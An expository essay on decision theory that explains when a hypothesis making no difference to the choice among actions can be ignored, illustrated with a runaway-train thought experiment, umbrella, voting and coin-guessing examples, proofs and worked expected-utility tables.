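# Ignoring hypotheses that make no difference to action

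## What does it mean for a hypothesis to make no difference to a choice?

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose among actions when she is unsure what will come of them. Often she is also unsure how the world works, and may take several hypotheses about it seriously. What she does may matter a great deal under some of these, but a hypothesis makes no difference to her choice if all the actions open to her would be equally good were it true. She can ignore any such hypothesis when she compares her actions, even if she thinks it very likely to be true. This rule comes up mostly in arguments about sceptical worries, such as the worry that one's whole life is a computer simulation, but it applies just as well to ordinary choices.

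*The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar* (2010), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example. A passenger is on a runaway train that is about to go over a cliff. She has two buttons in front of her, labeled "eject" and "self-destruct painfully". Omega, an imaginary being who knows everything and never lies, tells her there is a 50% chance that both buttons are fake, in which case she will die whatever she does. She should press "eject", because it saves her life if the buttons work and she loses nothing if they are fake. If Omega raises the chance to 99%, "eject" is still the better button. She also presses "eject" when Omega tells her only that there is some chance the buttons are fake, and she cannot estimate that chance because it depends on her prior assumptions about the nature of the universe.

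The post's general rule is that one can ignore any possible state of the universe in which "my actions are irrelevant to my utility". The rule is meant for possibilities such as being a brain in a jar, a simulated person or a Boltzmann brain (a brain that particles form by chance, complete with a lifetime of apparent experiences, and that dissolves a moment later). Nobody knows how to assign probabilities to these possibilities, and the rule is attractive because it seems to make doing so unnecessary. Whether it does depends on what "irrelevant to my utility" means, which requires a few definitions.

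### Hypotheses and their weights

A hypothesis, or world model, describes how the world works and gives probabilities for outcomes and observations, given what one does. The passenger has two hypotheses, that the buttons work and that they are fake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets up the standard theory in terms of "states", which are things outside a person's control that influence the outcome. It assumes at first that a state and an act together determine exactly one outcome. A hypothesis can instead leave more than one outcome possible, as "the ejector seat works nine times out of ten" does.

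Each hypothesis has a weight, the probability that the person currently assigns to it. Its weight before some piece of evidence comes in is its prior, and its weight afterwards is its posterior. To get from one to the other she needs the likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule connects the three:

posterior of h = (prior of h × likelihood under h) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses)

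Suppose there is a lamp above the buttons, and the passenger knows that it is on in 80% of trains with working buttons and in 20% of trains with fake ones. She starts from Omega's 50% and sees that the lamp is on. Her posterior probability for working buttons is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%, and the probability of fake buttons falls from 50% to 20%. The arithmetic is the same whether these numbers are read as her degrees of belief, as objective chances, or as the degrees of belief that her evidence warrants.

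The lamp also lets her make her choice depend on what she sees. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history of actions and observations. With two buttons and two states of the lamp, she has four policies, such as "eject if the lamp is on, self-destruct if it is off". *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a more technical forum post, defines policies alongside environments, which are what hypotheses describe. An environment assigns a probability distribution over observations to every finite history that ends with an action, and a policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every finite history that ends with an observation. On this definition, a policy may choose actions at random. The difference between an action and a policy hardly matters for a single button press with no lamp, but it starts to matter when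 one action affects what a person can find out or do later.

### Utility and expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome. These preferences need not be selfish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or prefer to die rather than let his child die, and his utilities will reflect that. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change which action is best.

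For the passenger, let a safe landing have utility 100, going over the cliff 10, and painful self-destruction 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With several hypotheses in play she takes the average in two steps, first within each hypothesis and then across them:

EU(a | h) = Σ P(o | a, h) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o

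EU(a) = Σ w(h) × EU(a | h), summed over the hypotheses h

Here a is an action, U(o) is the utility of outcome o and w(h) is the weight of hypothesis h. The second line is the mixture, the probability-weighted combination of her hypotheses. For the train it gives these values:

| Chance that both buttons are fake | "Eject" | "Self-destruct" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50% | 55 | 5 | 50 |
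| 99% | 10.9 | 9.9 | 1 |

The difference is always 100 times the weight of working buttons. It shrinks as fake buttons become more probable, but it never changes sign, and it reaches zero only if the passenger is completely certain that the buttons are fake. This is why she can press "eject" without knowing the probability. (The table uses the same chance of fake buttons for both actions, because pressing a button does not affect whether it is fake and is no evidence about it either. There are odd cases where an action is evidence about the state of the world, and decision theorists disagree about how to handle them.)

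### The definition

A hypothesis h is **neutral** for a set of available actions and a utility function if there is a finite number c such that EU(a | h) = c for every action a in the set. "Both buttons are fake" is neutral for the passenger's two buttons, with c = 10. A hypothesis is nearly neutral if the actions' expected utilities under it differ only slightly.

The definition does not require c to be zero or low. If a choice makes no difference under a hypothesis, it doesn't follow that nothing has any value under it, because the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary. The passenger could add 1,000 to every utility, and fake buttons would still be neutral, with c = 1,010.

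A neutral hypothesis may still be true, and setting it aside means only leaving it out of the choice. At 99%, the passenger should still expect to die, and *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar* describes its writer as "pretty sad" at that point in the story.

A neutral hypothesis need not be improbable. The passenger can give a weight of 99% to the hypothesis that the buttons are fake, and it is still neutral. She may give a weight of only one in a thousand to the hypothesis that a careless electrician has swapped the wires, so that "eject" blows her up and "self-destruct" ejects her. But that hypothesis favours "self-destruct" by 100, which makes it as far from neutral as any in the example. She might still ignore it because it is so much less likely than correct wiring. That is a different reason from neutrality, and it would no longer be a good one if she came to think the swap was more likely.

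Randomness is also a poor guide to whether a hypothesis makes a difference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry and unencumbered 10. With a 60% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She can't influence the random weather, but taking the umbrella still has higher expected utility. If the chance of rain drops to 50%, leaving the umbrella also has expected utility 5, and the hypothesis "there is a 50% chance of rain" is neutral. The rain is still random and the two actions still lead to different outcomes, but their expected utilities happen to be equal. A hypothesis under which everything is random is neutral if every action gives the *same* probabilities of the same outcomes and the person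 has no other reason to prefer one action to another.

That last proviso matters because the effort an action takes can stop a hypothesis from being neutral, even when actions have no effect on the outside world. Suppose the "eject" button is stiff, and pressing it hurts the passenger's thumb, which lowers utility by 1. If the buttons are fake, "eject" now has utility 9 and "self-destruct" has 10, so the hypothesis is only nearly neutral. At a 99% chance of fake buttons, the two actions tie at 9.9 each. Above 99%, the passenger does better on average by pressing "self-destruct". Most people wouldn't feel this way about a sore thumb, but it follows from the numbers. A small loss of utility can decide the choice when the hypothesis under which it matters is almost certain.

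A hypothesis can also fail to be neutral because of what the agent would experience. A brain in a jar might have simulated surroundings that respond to its decisions. If it decides to put its hand on the stove, it feels pain, even though nothing outside the jar burns, so the hypothesis is not neutral for someone who cares about pain. *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar* treats the jar, the simulation and the Boltzmann brain as "the same possibility", but they differ in whether they are neutral.

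### Neutral for whom, and among which actions?

A hypothesis can be neutral for one person but not for another. Suppose two passengers both think the buttons are fake. One cares only about how the journey ends, so if the buttons are fake, it doesn't matter to her which one she presses. The other would much rather die having tried to save herself, so for her, pressing "eject" is better than pressing "self-destruct" even if neither button does anything.

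Two people can disagree in this way even when they rank all the outcomes in the same order, because how much better one outcome is than another also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a second set of utilities for the umbrella example that keeps the order the same: 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and unencumbered. At a 50% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 5, so the hypothesis that was neutral for the first walker gives the second a reason to leave the umbrella behind.

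The set of actions matters at least as much, and the train example oversimplifies it slightly. Omega tells the passenger that she will die whatever she does, but some of her actions could still be better than others. Imagine that she also has a telephone, and has time either to press a button or to call her family, but not both. If she calls, she will certainly go over the cliff, but the call adds 5 to her utility, for a total of 15 whether or not the buttons work. The hypothesis that both buttons are fake is then no longer neutral, because under it calling has a utility of 15 and pressing either button has a utility of 10. If the chance that the buttons are fake is 50%, she should still press "eject", which has an expected utility of 55. If the chance is 99%, she should call, because the expected utility of pressing "eject" is only 10.9. Calling becomes the better choice when the chance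 that the buttons work falls below 5/90, or about 5.6%.

So if the train has a telephone, the passenger can no longer ignore how probable it is that the buttons are fake. Adding an option can stop a hypothesis from being neutral. Removing options can make a hypothesis neutral, and if only one action is available, every hypothesis that gives it a finite expected utility is neutral, because there is nothing to choose between. One therefore has to check whether the list of actions is complete before setting a hypothesis aside.

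### Earlier versions of the rule

The idea is older than the forum post. In 1901 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in a passage that appears in Erraticus' *Truth as Pragmatism's Only Hope* (2022), wrote that in any investigation we must hope for some success if we persist, because otherwise "nothing that we can do can avail". Much as in the train example, inquiry can only achieve its aim if success is possible, so we should go ahead as if it is. But Peirce adds that if success were impossible we might as well give up inquiring, which suggests that the hopeless case is not quite neutral between continuing and stopping. Inquiry takes effort, so if it is bound to fail, a person who values her time does slightly better by stopping. The case for continuing therefore depends on success being valuable enough, and likely enough, to justify the effort.

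A more exact parallel is one of the axioms in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a founding work of modern decision theory. Suppose that two bets both pay $100 if a certain event happens, and differ only in what they pay if it does not. Under Savage's axiom, a person who prefers the first bet should still prefer it if both bets instead pay nothing when the event happens. The shared payoff should not affect the comparison. The passenger's two buttons fit this axiom, because if the buttons are fake, both lead over the cliff. The umbrella at a 50% chance of rain does not, because there the two actions have the same expected utility but different outcomes. Neutrality is therefore the broader notion, but it also assumes more. Savage's axiom is only about preferences, and he derives probabilities and utilities from it and his other axioms, whereas defining a neutral hypothesis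 requires having probabilities and utilities already.

The 2010 post was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Forcing Anthropics* (2009), which asks what justifies anyone in believing that they are not a Boltzmann brain. Its comments include informal versions of the rule. One commenter argues that Boltzmann brains "obey little or no causality" and so cannot benefit from being rational. Another grants that the hypothesis is reasonable, but says that it makes trying to optimise outcomes futile, and concludes that an agent has to *assume* an objective, causal reality before using decision theory.

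That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Assuming that a hypothesis is false changes one's beliefs, and the change carries over into every other choice, including those for which the hypothesis is not neutral. If a passenger only sets aside the possibility of fake buttons while deciding between two buttons, she can consider it again when she notices the telephone, but if she has assumed that the buttons work, she will press "eject" at 99% and never make the call.

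## Why does leaving it out not change the best action?

A neutral hypothesis adds the same amount to the expected utility of every action, so leaving it out cannot change which action is best. A few lines of algebra make this precise. They also show how much the passenger can leave unknown, and how much expected utility she could lose by applying the rule to a hypothesis that is not quite neutral.

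### The proof

Call the neutral hypothesis N and its weight w, and let c be the expected utility that every action has under it. The other hypotheses share the remaining weight, 1 − w. To leave N out, one divides each of their weights by 1 − w, so that they add up to 1 again. Statisticians call this renormalising. With the renormalised weights, the expected utility of an action a is

R(a) = Σ [w(h) ÷ (1 − w)] × EU(a | h), summed over every hypothesis h except N

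With N included, it is

EU(a) = wc + (1 − w) × R(a)

Now take two actions, a and b, and subtract one expected utility from the other. The term wc is the same in both, so it drops out:

EU(a) − EU(b) = (1 − w) × (R(a) − R(b))

As long as w is below 1, the factor 1 − w is positive, so the two differences have the same sign. Leaving N out therefore doesn't change whether a is better than b, worse than b, or tied with it. Since this is true of every pair of actions, the whole ranking stays the same. If w is exactly 1, all the actions tie and there is no remaining weight to renormalise.

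Going from R to EU is like changing the unit and the zero point of the utility scale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a positive linear transformation. The step in which wc drops out works because expected utility is a plain weighted sum. (Theories that give up Savage's axiom about shared payoffs, known as the sure-thing principle, score actions differently.)

In a version of the train example with rounder numbers, going over the cliff has utility 0, a safe landing 100, and painful self-destruction −10. If the passenger presses neither button, she goes over the cliff. There is a 99% chance that both buttons are fake.

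| Action | Buttons fake (99%) | Buttons work (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eject" | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Self-destruct" | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |

There are only two hypotheses here, so R is the column for working buttons. It ranks the actions in the same order as the last column, and only the sizes of the gaps differ. "Eject" beats doing nothing by 100 if the buttons work, and by 1 overall.

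### What the passenger can leave unknown

Neither w nor c affects the ranking, so she doesn't have to know either. Suppose a crash with fake buttons has utility −500 instead of the 0 she assumed. Then "eject" scores −494, doing nothing −495 and "self-destruct" −495.1. All the scores are much lower, but the gaps between them are still 1 and 0.1.

Every value of w below 100% also gives the same ranking, as in the last version of the story in *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar*. The passenger doesn't even need a single probability. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves uses a set of probability functions to represent the state of mind of someone whose evidence is too poor to support one exact probability. Such a person has trouble choosing if different functions in the set rank different acts best. If the passenger's functions differ only in the weight they give to fake buttons, and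 none of them makes it 100%, "eject" ranks best under all of them.

She still needs a view about the remaining hypotheses. Suppose she also thinks the careless electrician may have swapped the wires. "Eject" is then better than "self-destruct" only if correct wiring is more likely than swapped wiring. She can compare those two without considering how likely the buttons are to be fake, because renormalising divides both weights by the same number, which doesn't change their ratio. But she can't get the ratio itself from the rule.

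Game theory has a similar result. A table of a player's payoffs has a row for each of her strategies and a column for each of her opponent's. Tewolde's *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (2021) gives the example of adding 10 dollars to her payoff in every outcome where the opponent plays his third strategy. This doesn't change which of her strategies are best, because her choice doesn't affect whether she gets the 10 dollars. In the passenger's problem, hypotheses take the place of the opponent's strategies, and their weights take the place of the probabilities with which he plays them. A neutral hypothesis is a column with the same number, c, in every row, so subtracting c from each entry leaves a column of zeros.

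The game also illustrates why c can matter. A player cannot choose her column, but she may care a great deal which one the other player picks. According to *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), games that differ only in their "nonstrategic" component, the part of each player's payoff that depends only on what the others do, can differ greatly in efficiency (how well their players do).

The passenger would have cared about c if she had been choosing between two trains at the station. Suppose both will run away, the first has fake buttons with probability 99% and the second with probability 50%, and she will press "eject" in either case. If c, the utility of a ride with fake buttons, is 0, the second train is better, with an expected utility of 50 against 1. If c is 200, the first is better, with 199 against 150. The proof does not cover this choice because it uses one weight w for all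 the actions, and here the probability of fake buttons depends on which train she boards. A proper hypothesis about how the world works would describe both trains, so "my buttons will be fake" is not really one at that point. A hypothesis on which only the first train has fake buttons is clearly not neutral.

### Is neutrality really necessary?

Neutrality is the only condition that makes it safe to leave a hypothesis out whatever else one believes. If two actions differ in value under a hypothesis, dropping it will change the choice for some set of other beliefs. With different beliefs the choice may stay the same, so people often leave out hypotheses that are not neutral without harm.

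To see this, let N now be a hypothesis that is not neutral, with a weight w somewhere between 0 and 1. Let a be the best action under N (or one of the best), and let b be an action that does worse than a under N, by an amount δ. Give all the remaining weight to a companion hypothesis M, under which every action has the same expected utility except b, which does better than the rest by a small amount ε. If one leaves N out, b is the best action. If one keeps N in, then

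EU(a) − EU(b) = wδ − (1 − w)ε

This is positive whenever ε is smaller than wδ ÷ (1 − w). Since δ and w are both positive, we can always pick an ε that small, and then b is no longer the best action.

The careless electrician example shows how leaving out an unlikely hypothesis can change the best action. Suppose the passenger gives a weight of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the wires are swapped, under which "self-destruct" has utility 100 and "eject" has −10. She gives the rest of the weight to the hypothesis that the train is so badly maintained that "self-destruct" does nothing and "eject" works once in a thousand tries. Under that hypothesis, "eject" has an expected utility of 0.1 and the other actions have 0. If she leaves out the swapped wires, she presses "eject". If she includes them, "self-destruct" has an expected utility of 0.1 and "eject" about 0.09, so she should press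 "self-destruct".

Ignoring a one-in-a-thousand chance of swapped wires seemed sensible when the rival hypothesis was correct wiring, because a lot was at stake if the wiring was correct. When hardly anything is at stake under the rival hypothesis, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to determine the best action.

Tewolde also proves a converse, which covers changes where each new payoff depends only on the old payoff in the same cell of the table. The only such changes that preserve a player's best responses in every possible game are those that multiply all her payoffs by one positive number and add a constant to each column. Wiping a column, by replacing every entry in it with 0, is not one of these changes, so it must alter somebody's best response in some games. Tewolde allows that other changes may be safe in a particular game because of its special features. For example, the neutral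 column is safe to wipe because its entries are equal.

### Hypotheses that cancel each other

A group of hypotheses can be neutral even if none of its members is. Suppose the labels have fallen off the buttons, and the passenger thinks each button is equally likely to be the one that ejects her, while the other would blow her up. The buttons' utilities differ by 110 under each hypothesis, but averaging over the two hypotheses gives each button an expected utility of 45. She can therefore leave out this pair of hypotheses when choosing between left and right, and decide by anything else that might favour one button, such as which is easier to reach.

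She has to leave out both hypotheses or neither, though. If she drops only one, the other gives her a strong but unfounded reason to press a particular button. The pair is also neutral only between the two buttons. Doing nothing has utility 0, so the same two hypotheses give her a strong reason to press one of them. And they cancel only while their weights are equal, which any evidence about the wiring could change.

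Greaves uses this kind of cancelling to answer a much bigger worry. Suppose someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects whom they meet and which children they conceive, and everything those children do is then a consequence of stopping. Greaves argues that such effects are unlikely to fade with time or to balance out. If each effect is an independent step up or down of the same size, the expected distance of their total from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. So the probability that helping the old lady will actually turn out for the best is close to one half.

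Helping the old lady could conceivably lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is just as plausible that not helping her would. If these two possibilities have equal weight, they add nothing to the difference in expected utility between the two actions, and the same is true of every other such pair. The remaining difference is the benefit to the old lady.

When the stakes are this high, giving the two stories roughly equal weight is not enough to guarantee that helping her is better. Suppose that helping her is worth 1 and the dictator is worth minus a million. If the story in which helping her leads to the dictator were more probable than its counterpart by just over one in a million, it would be better to walk past.

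The philosopher James Lenman objects that there is no good reason to make the probabilities equal. Doing so relies on the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities deserve the same probability if the evidence doesn't favour any of them, and that principle leads to contradictions. If all I know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves grants that the principle doesn't hold in every case, but thinks some restricted version must be true, since otherwise we could not draw conclusions from medical trials, which usually start from a prior that favours no result. This seems right for the old lady, because the two stories are mirror images and it is hard to think of a reason to believe one that wouldn't support the other equally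 well.

Many real choices are not like this. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments rest on different evidence, and nothing guarantees that they balance. A donor who ignores the effects on population because they "could go either way" is assuming, without grounds, that the arguments balance exactly.

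### Nearly neutral hypotheses

What if the actions differ under N, but only slightly? Let d be the gap between the best and the worst action under N. Let a be the best action with N included, and b the best with N left out. By choosing b, a person loses

EU(a) − EU(b) = w × (EU(a | N) − EU(b | N)) + (1 − w) × (R(a) − R(b))

The difference under N is at most d, and the difference in R is at most zero because b has the highest R of all the actions. So she loses at most wd by leaving out N.

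Leaving N out often doesn't change the best action. If b leads every other action in R by more than wd ÷ (1 − w), it is still the best action when N is included. The required margin gets large as w approaches 1.

Small differences most often come from effort, as with the stiff "eject" button. Suppose both buttons are stiff, and pressing either one lowers the passenger's utility by 2, whether or not the button works.

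| Action | Buttons fake (99%) | Buttons work (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Eject" | −2 | 98 | −1 |
| "Self-destruct" | −2 | −12 | −2.1 |

If she leaves out the fake buttons, she compares 98 with 0 and presses "eject". That is the wrong choice, because with everything included "eject" scores −1 and sitting still scores 0. She ends up 1 below the best score, which is within the bound of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.

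She loses 2 whenever she presses "eject", but gains 100 only if the buttons work, so the expected gain shrinks as fake buttons become more likely, while the loss stays the same. The two are equal when there is a 98% chance that the buttons are fake. Below that, pressing "eject" is better than doing nothing. If the buttons are fake, "eject" and "self-destruct" are still equally good, because she loses 2 by pressing either. The hypothesis of fake buttons can affect her choice only because she also has the option of doing nothing.

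Voters face the same problem. One person's vote almost never decides an election, and if it doesn't, the only difference between voting and staying at home is the trouble of going. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, note that much of the theory of their day had concluded that voting is irrational, because the trouble usually outweighs the expected benefit. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, calculate that benefit. In the standard model, the gain from voting is the probability of casting the deciding vote, times the benefit of having one's candidate win, minus the trouble of voting. In a close election with a million voters, where each candidate expects between 47% and 53% of the vote, the chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 120,000. A voter for whom the result is worth $10,000 therefore gains a little over 8 cents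 on average, before subtracting the trouble of voting.

If she leaves out the possibility that her vote won't matter, she will think she is being offered $10,000 to go to the polling station. If the trip costs her $5 worth of time, she loses about $4.92 by going, just under the bound.

Edlin and colleagues conclude that voting can still be worthwhile, because many voters care about their fellow citizens as well as themselves. If the million voters come from a population of three million, and the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, a vote produces $250 of expected benefit. Someone who gives other people's benefits a tenth of the weight of her own should vote if it costs her less than $25. This calculation has to include the probability of casting the deciding vote, however small it is.

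Once the voter is in the polling booth, the cost of the trip is the same whichever candidate she picks. The hypothesis that her vote won't decide the election is now neutral between her options, so she can vote as if it will. Suppose that one candidate would make her $10,000 richer and the other is worth $10 more to each of the three million citizens. Even if she gives a dollar to someone else a tenth of the weight of a dollar to herself, the weighted benefit to the others is $3 million, and she should vote for their candidate. She would reach the same answer if the chance of deciding the election were a thousand times smaller. This fits the paper's account of *how* people vote, in which the common good matters more, relative to the voter's own interests, as the population grows.

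*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) contains a more general theorem about acting on the wrong probabilities. For a family of learning algorithms that make a series of H decisions, it bounds the reward that an algorithm can lose by starting from a mistaken prior. The bound includes the factor H²ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the mistaken prior and the correct one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Leaving out a hypothesis of weight w and renormalising moves the prior by a distance of exactly w. The theorem covers every kind of mistake in the prior, and many decisions instead of one, but its bound does not depend on d, so it is generally not zero when the missing hypothesis is neutral. For a single choice, the bound wd is much more useful.

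### Comparing actions without scoring them

In practice, the proof saves a great deal of thought. The forum post *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the example of somebody choosing lunch. To work out the full expected utility of each dish, he would have to consider everything he cares about, from his father's collection of old milk bottles to tiny genetically engineered dragons in the future. But he only needs the *difference* in expected utility between a lamb karahi and a burrito, and nearly everything he cares about is the same either way. The post describes his view of the world as a large diagram of causes and effects. He can start at the lunch, follow the effects outwards, and stop where the difference between the two dishes falls to zero.

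Greaves makes the same point in reply to the philosopher Fred Feldman, who argued that we are even worse at telling which act has the higher expected value than at telling which will turn out better. Feldman assumed that we would first have to estimate each act's expected value. Greaves agrees that this would be far harder, but replies that we don't need those estimates to tell which act has the higher expected value.

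The post predicts that these differences will quickly fall to zero, which can be true of the expected differences between the two lunches but not of the actual ones. If the burrito takes two minutes longer, the delay can affect who meets whom and which children are born, just as helping the old lady can. But for each distant effect of choosing the burrito, there is an equally likely counterpart for the karahi, so these effects can cancel out in his expectations. If he has a definite reason to think that one dish has worse distant effects, such as a view about the farming of lambs, he can't stop considering them so soon.

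Ignoring a neutral hypothesis also saves work only if one can recognise that it is neutral without calculating expected utilities. The passenger can do this for fake buttons because she knows that no wire connects them to anything. In the umbrella case with a 50% chance of rain, the only way to find out that the hypothesis is neutral is to calculate both expected utilities, so ignoring it afterwards saves no work.

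Thinking also takes effort whether or not the buttons are real, just as pressing a stiff button does. Even if the buttons take no effort to press, when there is a 99% chance that they are fake, the best choice is worth only 1 more than doing nothing. If the effort of working out which button to press is equivalent to losing 2, the passenger would do better not to start.

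## Can it be left out while one is still learning from evidence?

The passenger on the train makes only one choice. Most people go on gathering evidence and making choices, and the evidence changes the weights of all their hypotheses, including any neutral ones. If someone leaves out a neutral hypothesis at the start, will she still draw the right conclusions from later evidence?

In the simplest case, she watches something that her actions don't affect, such as a coin that somebody else keeps tossing. Each hypothesis then gives the same probabilities for what she will see, whatever she does. If she leaves one out, she will still compare the others with each other correctly. But she will give each of them too high a probability, which can lead her to choose badly as soon as her options change.

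### Updating without the neutral hypothesis

Let N again be the neutral hypothesis, with weight w, and let h and k be two of the others. Bayes' rule divides by the same sum over all the hypotheses to get each posterior, so if we divide the posterior of h by that of k, the sum cancels:

posterior of h ÷ posterior of k = (prior of h ÷ prior of k) × (likelihood under h ÷ likelihood under k)

N affected the two posteriors only through that sum, so neither its weight nor its likelihood appears here. Leaving N out beforehand divides both priors by 1 − w, so their ratio stays the same. The remaining weights must add up to 1, so their ratios determine them. Dropping N and then updating therefore gives exactly the same weights as updating and then dropping N, however much evidence there is.

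The one exception is when the evidence is impossible under every remaining hypothesis. Suppose someone has left out the possibility that a coin is fair, and thinks it has either two heads or two tails. If she sees one head and one tail, both remaining hypotheses have a likelihood of zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. She has to bring back the hypothesis that the coin is fair before she can conclude anything.

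Soares (2016) points out in *Odds form to probability form* that the ratio formula works for any two hypotheses, whereas the formula for a single posterior needs a complete list of hypotheses that don't overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* builds its rules of inference on the ratio because the sum in Bayes' rule, which is the overall probability of the evidence, is usually difficult or even impossible to assess.

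Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the example of a detective investigating a murder. Before looking at the weapon, the detective thinks there is an 80% chance that Reverend Green did it, 8% that Mrs. White did and 4% that Colonel Mustard did, which leaves 8% for everybody else. The weapon turns out to be a wrench, which Green would have used with probability 60%, White with 90% and Mustard with 30%. The odds between the three go from 20 : 2 : 1 to 40 : 6 : 1, however the remaining 8% is divided among the other suspects.

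The detective needs only these odds to decide which of the three to question first, provided that questioning any of them would be equally useless if somebody else did it, which makes that hypothesis neutral. To decide whether to charge Green, he needs the probability that Green is guilty, which the odds don't give him. That probability is about 85% if no culprit outside the three would have used a wrench, and about 75% if any such culprit certainly would have.

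### A coin with three hypotheses

Suppose a person guesses how a coin will land, and gets utility 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. She gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair, 0.05 to the hypothesis that it lands heads 80% of the time, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that it lands heads 20% of the time. The fair-coin hypothesis is neutral, because either guess has an expected utility of 0.5 under it. Before her next guess, she sees three heads and then a tail.

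| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of three heads, then a tail | Posterior | Posterior without the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.9 | 0.0625 | 0.9118 | left out |
| 80% heads | 0.05 | 0.1024 | 0.0830 | 0.9412 |
| 20% heads | 0.05 | 0.0064 | 0.0052 | 0.0588 |

In both of the posterior columns, 80% heads is 16 times as probable as 20% heads. But the probability that the next toss will be heads is very different. With the fair coin included it is

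0.9118 × 0.5 + 0.0830 × 0.8 + 0.0052 × 0.2 ≈ 0.52

and without it, it is

0.9412 × 0.8 + 0.0588 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76

Either way, she should guess heads. She can find the best guess without these calculations. Each head multiplies the odds of 80% heads against 20% heads by four, and each tail divides them by four. So she should guess whichever side has come up more often, even if she started with a weight of 0.999 for the fair coin.

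She can guess well without knowing that the fair coin's weight has gone up slightly, from 0.9 to 0.912. The four tosses favour the 80%-heads coin over the fair coin, but they count so heavily against the 20%-heads coin that the two biased coins together lose weight.

### When the options change

Now somebody offers her a ticket that costs 0.60 and pays 1 if the next toss is heads. If she includes the fair coin, the ticket is worth about 0.52 to her, and she would lose about 0.08 on average by buying it. If she has left the fair coin out, she thinks the ticket is worth 0.76 and expects to gain 0.16, so she buys it.

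Neither the coin nor the evidence has changed since she made her guess. But if the coin is fair, buying the ticket loses 0.10 on average and not buying it loses nothing, so the fair coin is no longer neutral. It would be neutral if the ticket cost exactly 0.50. It would also be neutral if she had to buy a ticket on either heads or tails, both at 0.60, because she would lose 0.10 on average either way. She could then go back to considering only the biased coins.

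She has the same problem if somebody asks her for a probability instead of a guess. One way to score such forecasts is to take the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better. If she forecasts an 80% chance of heads, she scores −0.22 when the coin lands heads and −1.61 when it lands tails. If the coin is fair, her choice of forecast affects her average score. She does best by forecasting 50%, which scores −0.69 on average, while forecasting 76% scores −0.86.

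Calculated with all three hypotheses, her expected score is about −0.69 if she forecasts 52%, and −0.83 if she forecasts 76%, the figure she gets by leaving out the fair coin. Leaving it out lowers her expected score even though both forecasts are on the right side of 50%.

No hypothesis about the next toss is neutral when a forecaster with this kind of score can name any probability. Her expected score under a hypothesis is highest only when she forecasts exactly the chance of heads that hypothesis gives. The fair coin becomes neutral only if her options are restricted. For example, if she can forecast only 80% heads or 20% heads, both have an expected score of −0.92 under the fair coin, and she can choose between them as she would choose between two guesses.

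This matters for anyone who wants accurate beliefs, not just to act well. According to *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2020), philosophers have tried to justify rules for revising beliefs by arguing that they are the best means to accurate credences (degrees of belief). If accuracy is scored in the way just described, someone who wants accurate credences can't leave the fair coin out of them at all. She can still leave it out when she bets on heads or tails, as long as she doesn't report the betting weights as her beliefs.

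### Setting aside without deleting

A commenter in the forum discussion *a boltzmann brain question* recommends going further than leaving such hypotheses out of a choice. The commenter thinks any statement implying that none of your actions matter "can be safely marked false", because if it is true, no decision you base on believing it can have consequences. The commenter therefore doesn't guess how probable such statements are.

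If a hypothesis is neutral for every choice a person will ever face, marking it false does no harm to her choices. But she would need to know that it is neutral for all of them before she marked it false. The fair coin is neutral for every guess, so after a hundred guesses she could easily conclude that nothing she does matters if the coin is fair. Then the ticket seller offers her a choice that does depend on whether the coin is fair. Marking the fair coin false also made the biased coins ten times as probable as they were, so she makes this choice using the wrong probabilities.

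She also can't recover the hypothesis that the coin is fair by updating. Marking it false gives it a prior of zero, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. Even if she tosses the coin a million times and half the tosses land heads, she will still think it is biased and be unsure only about which way.

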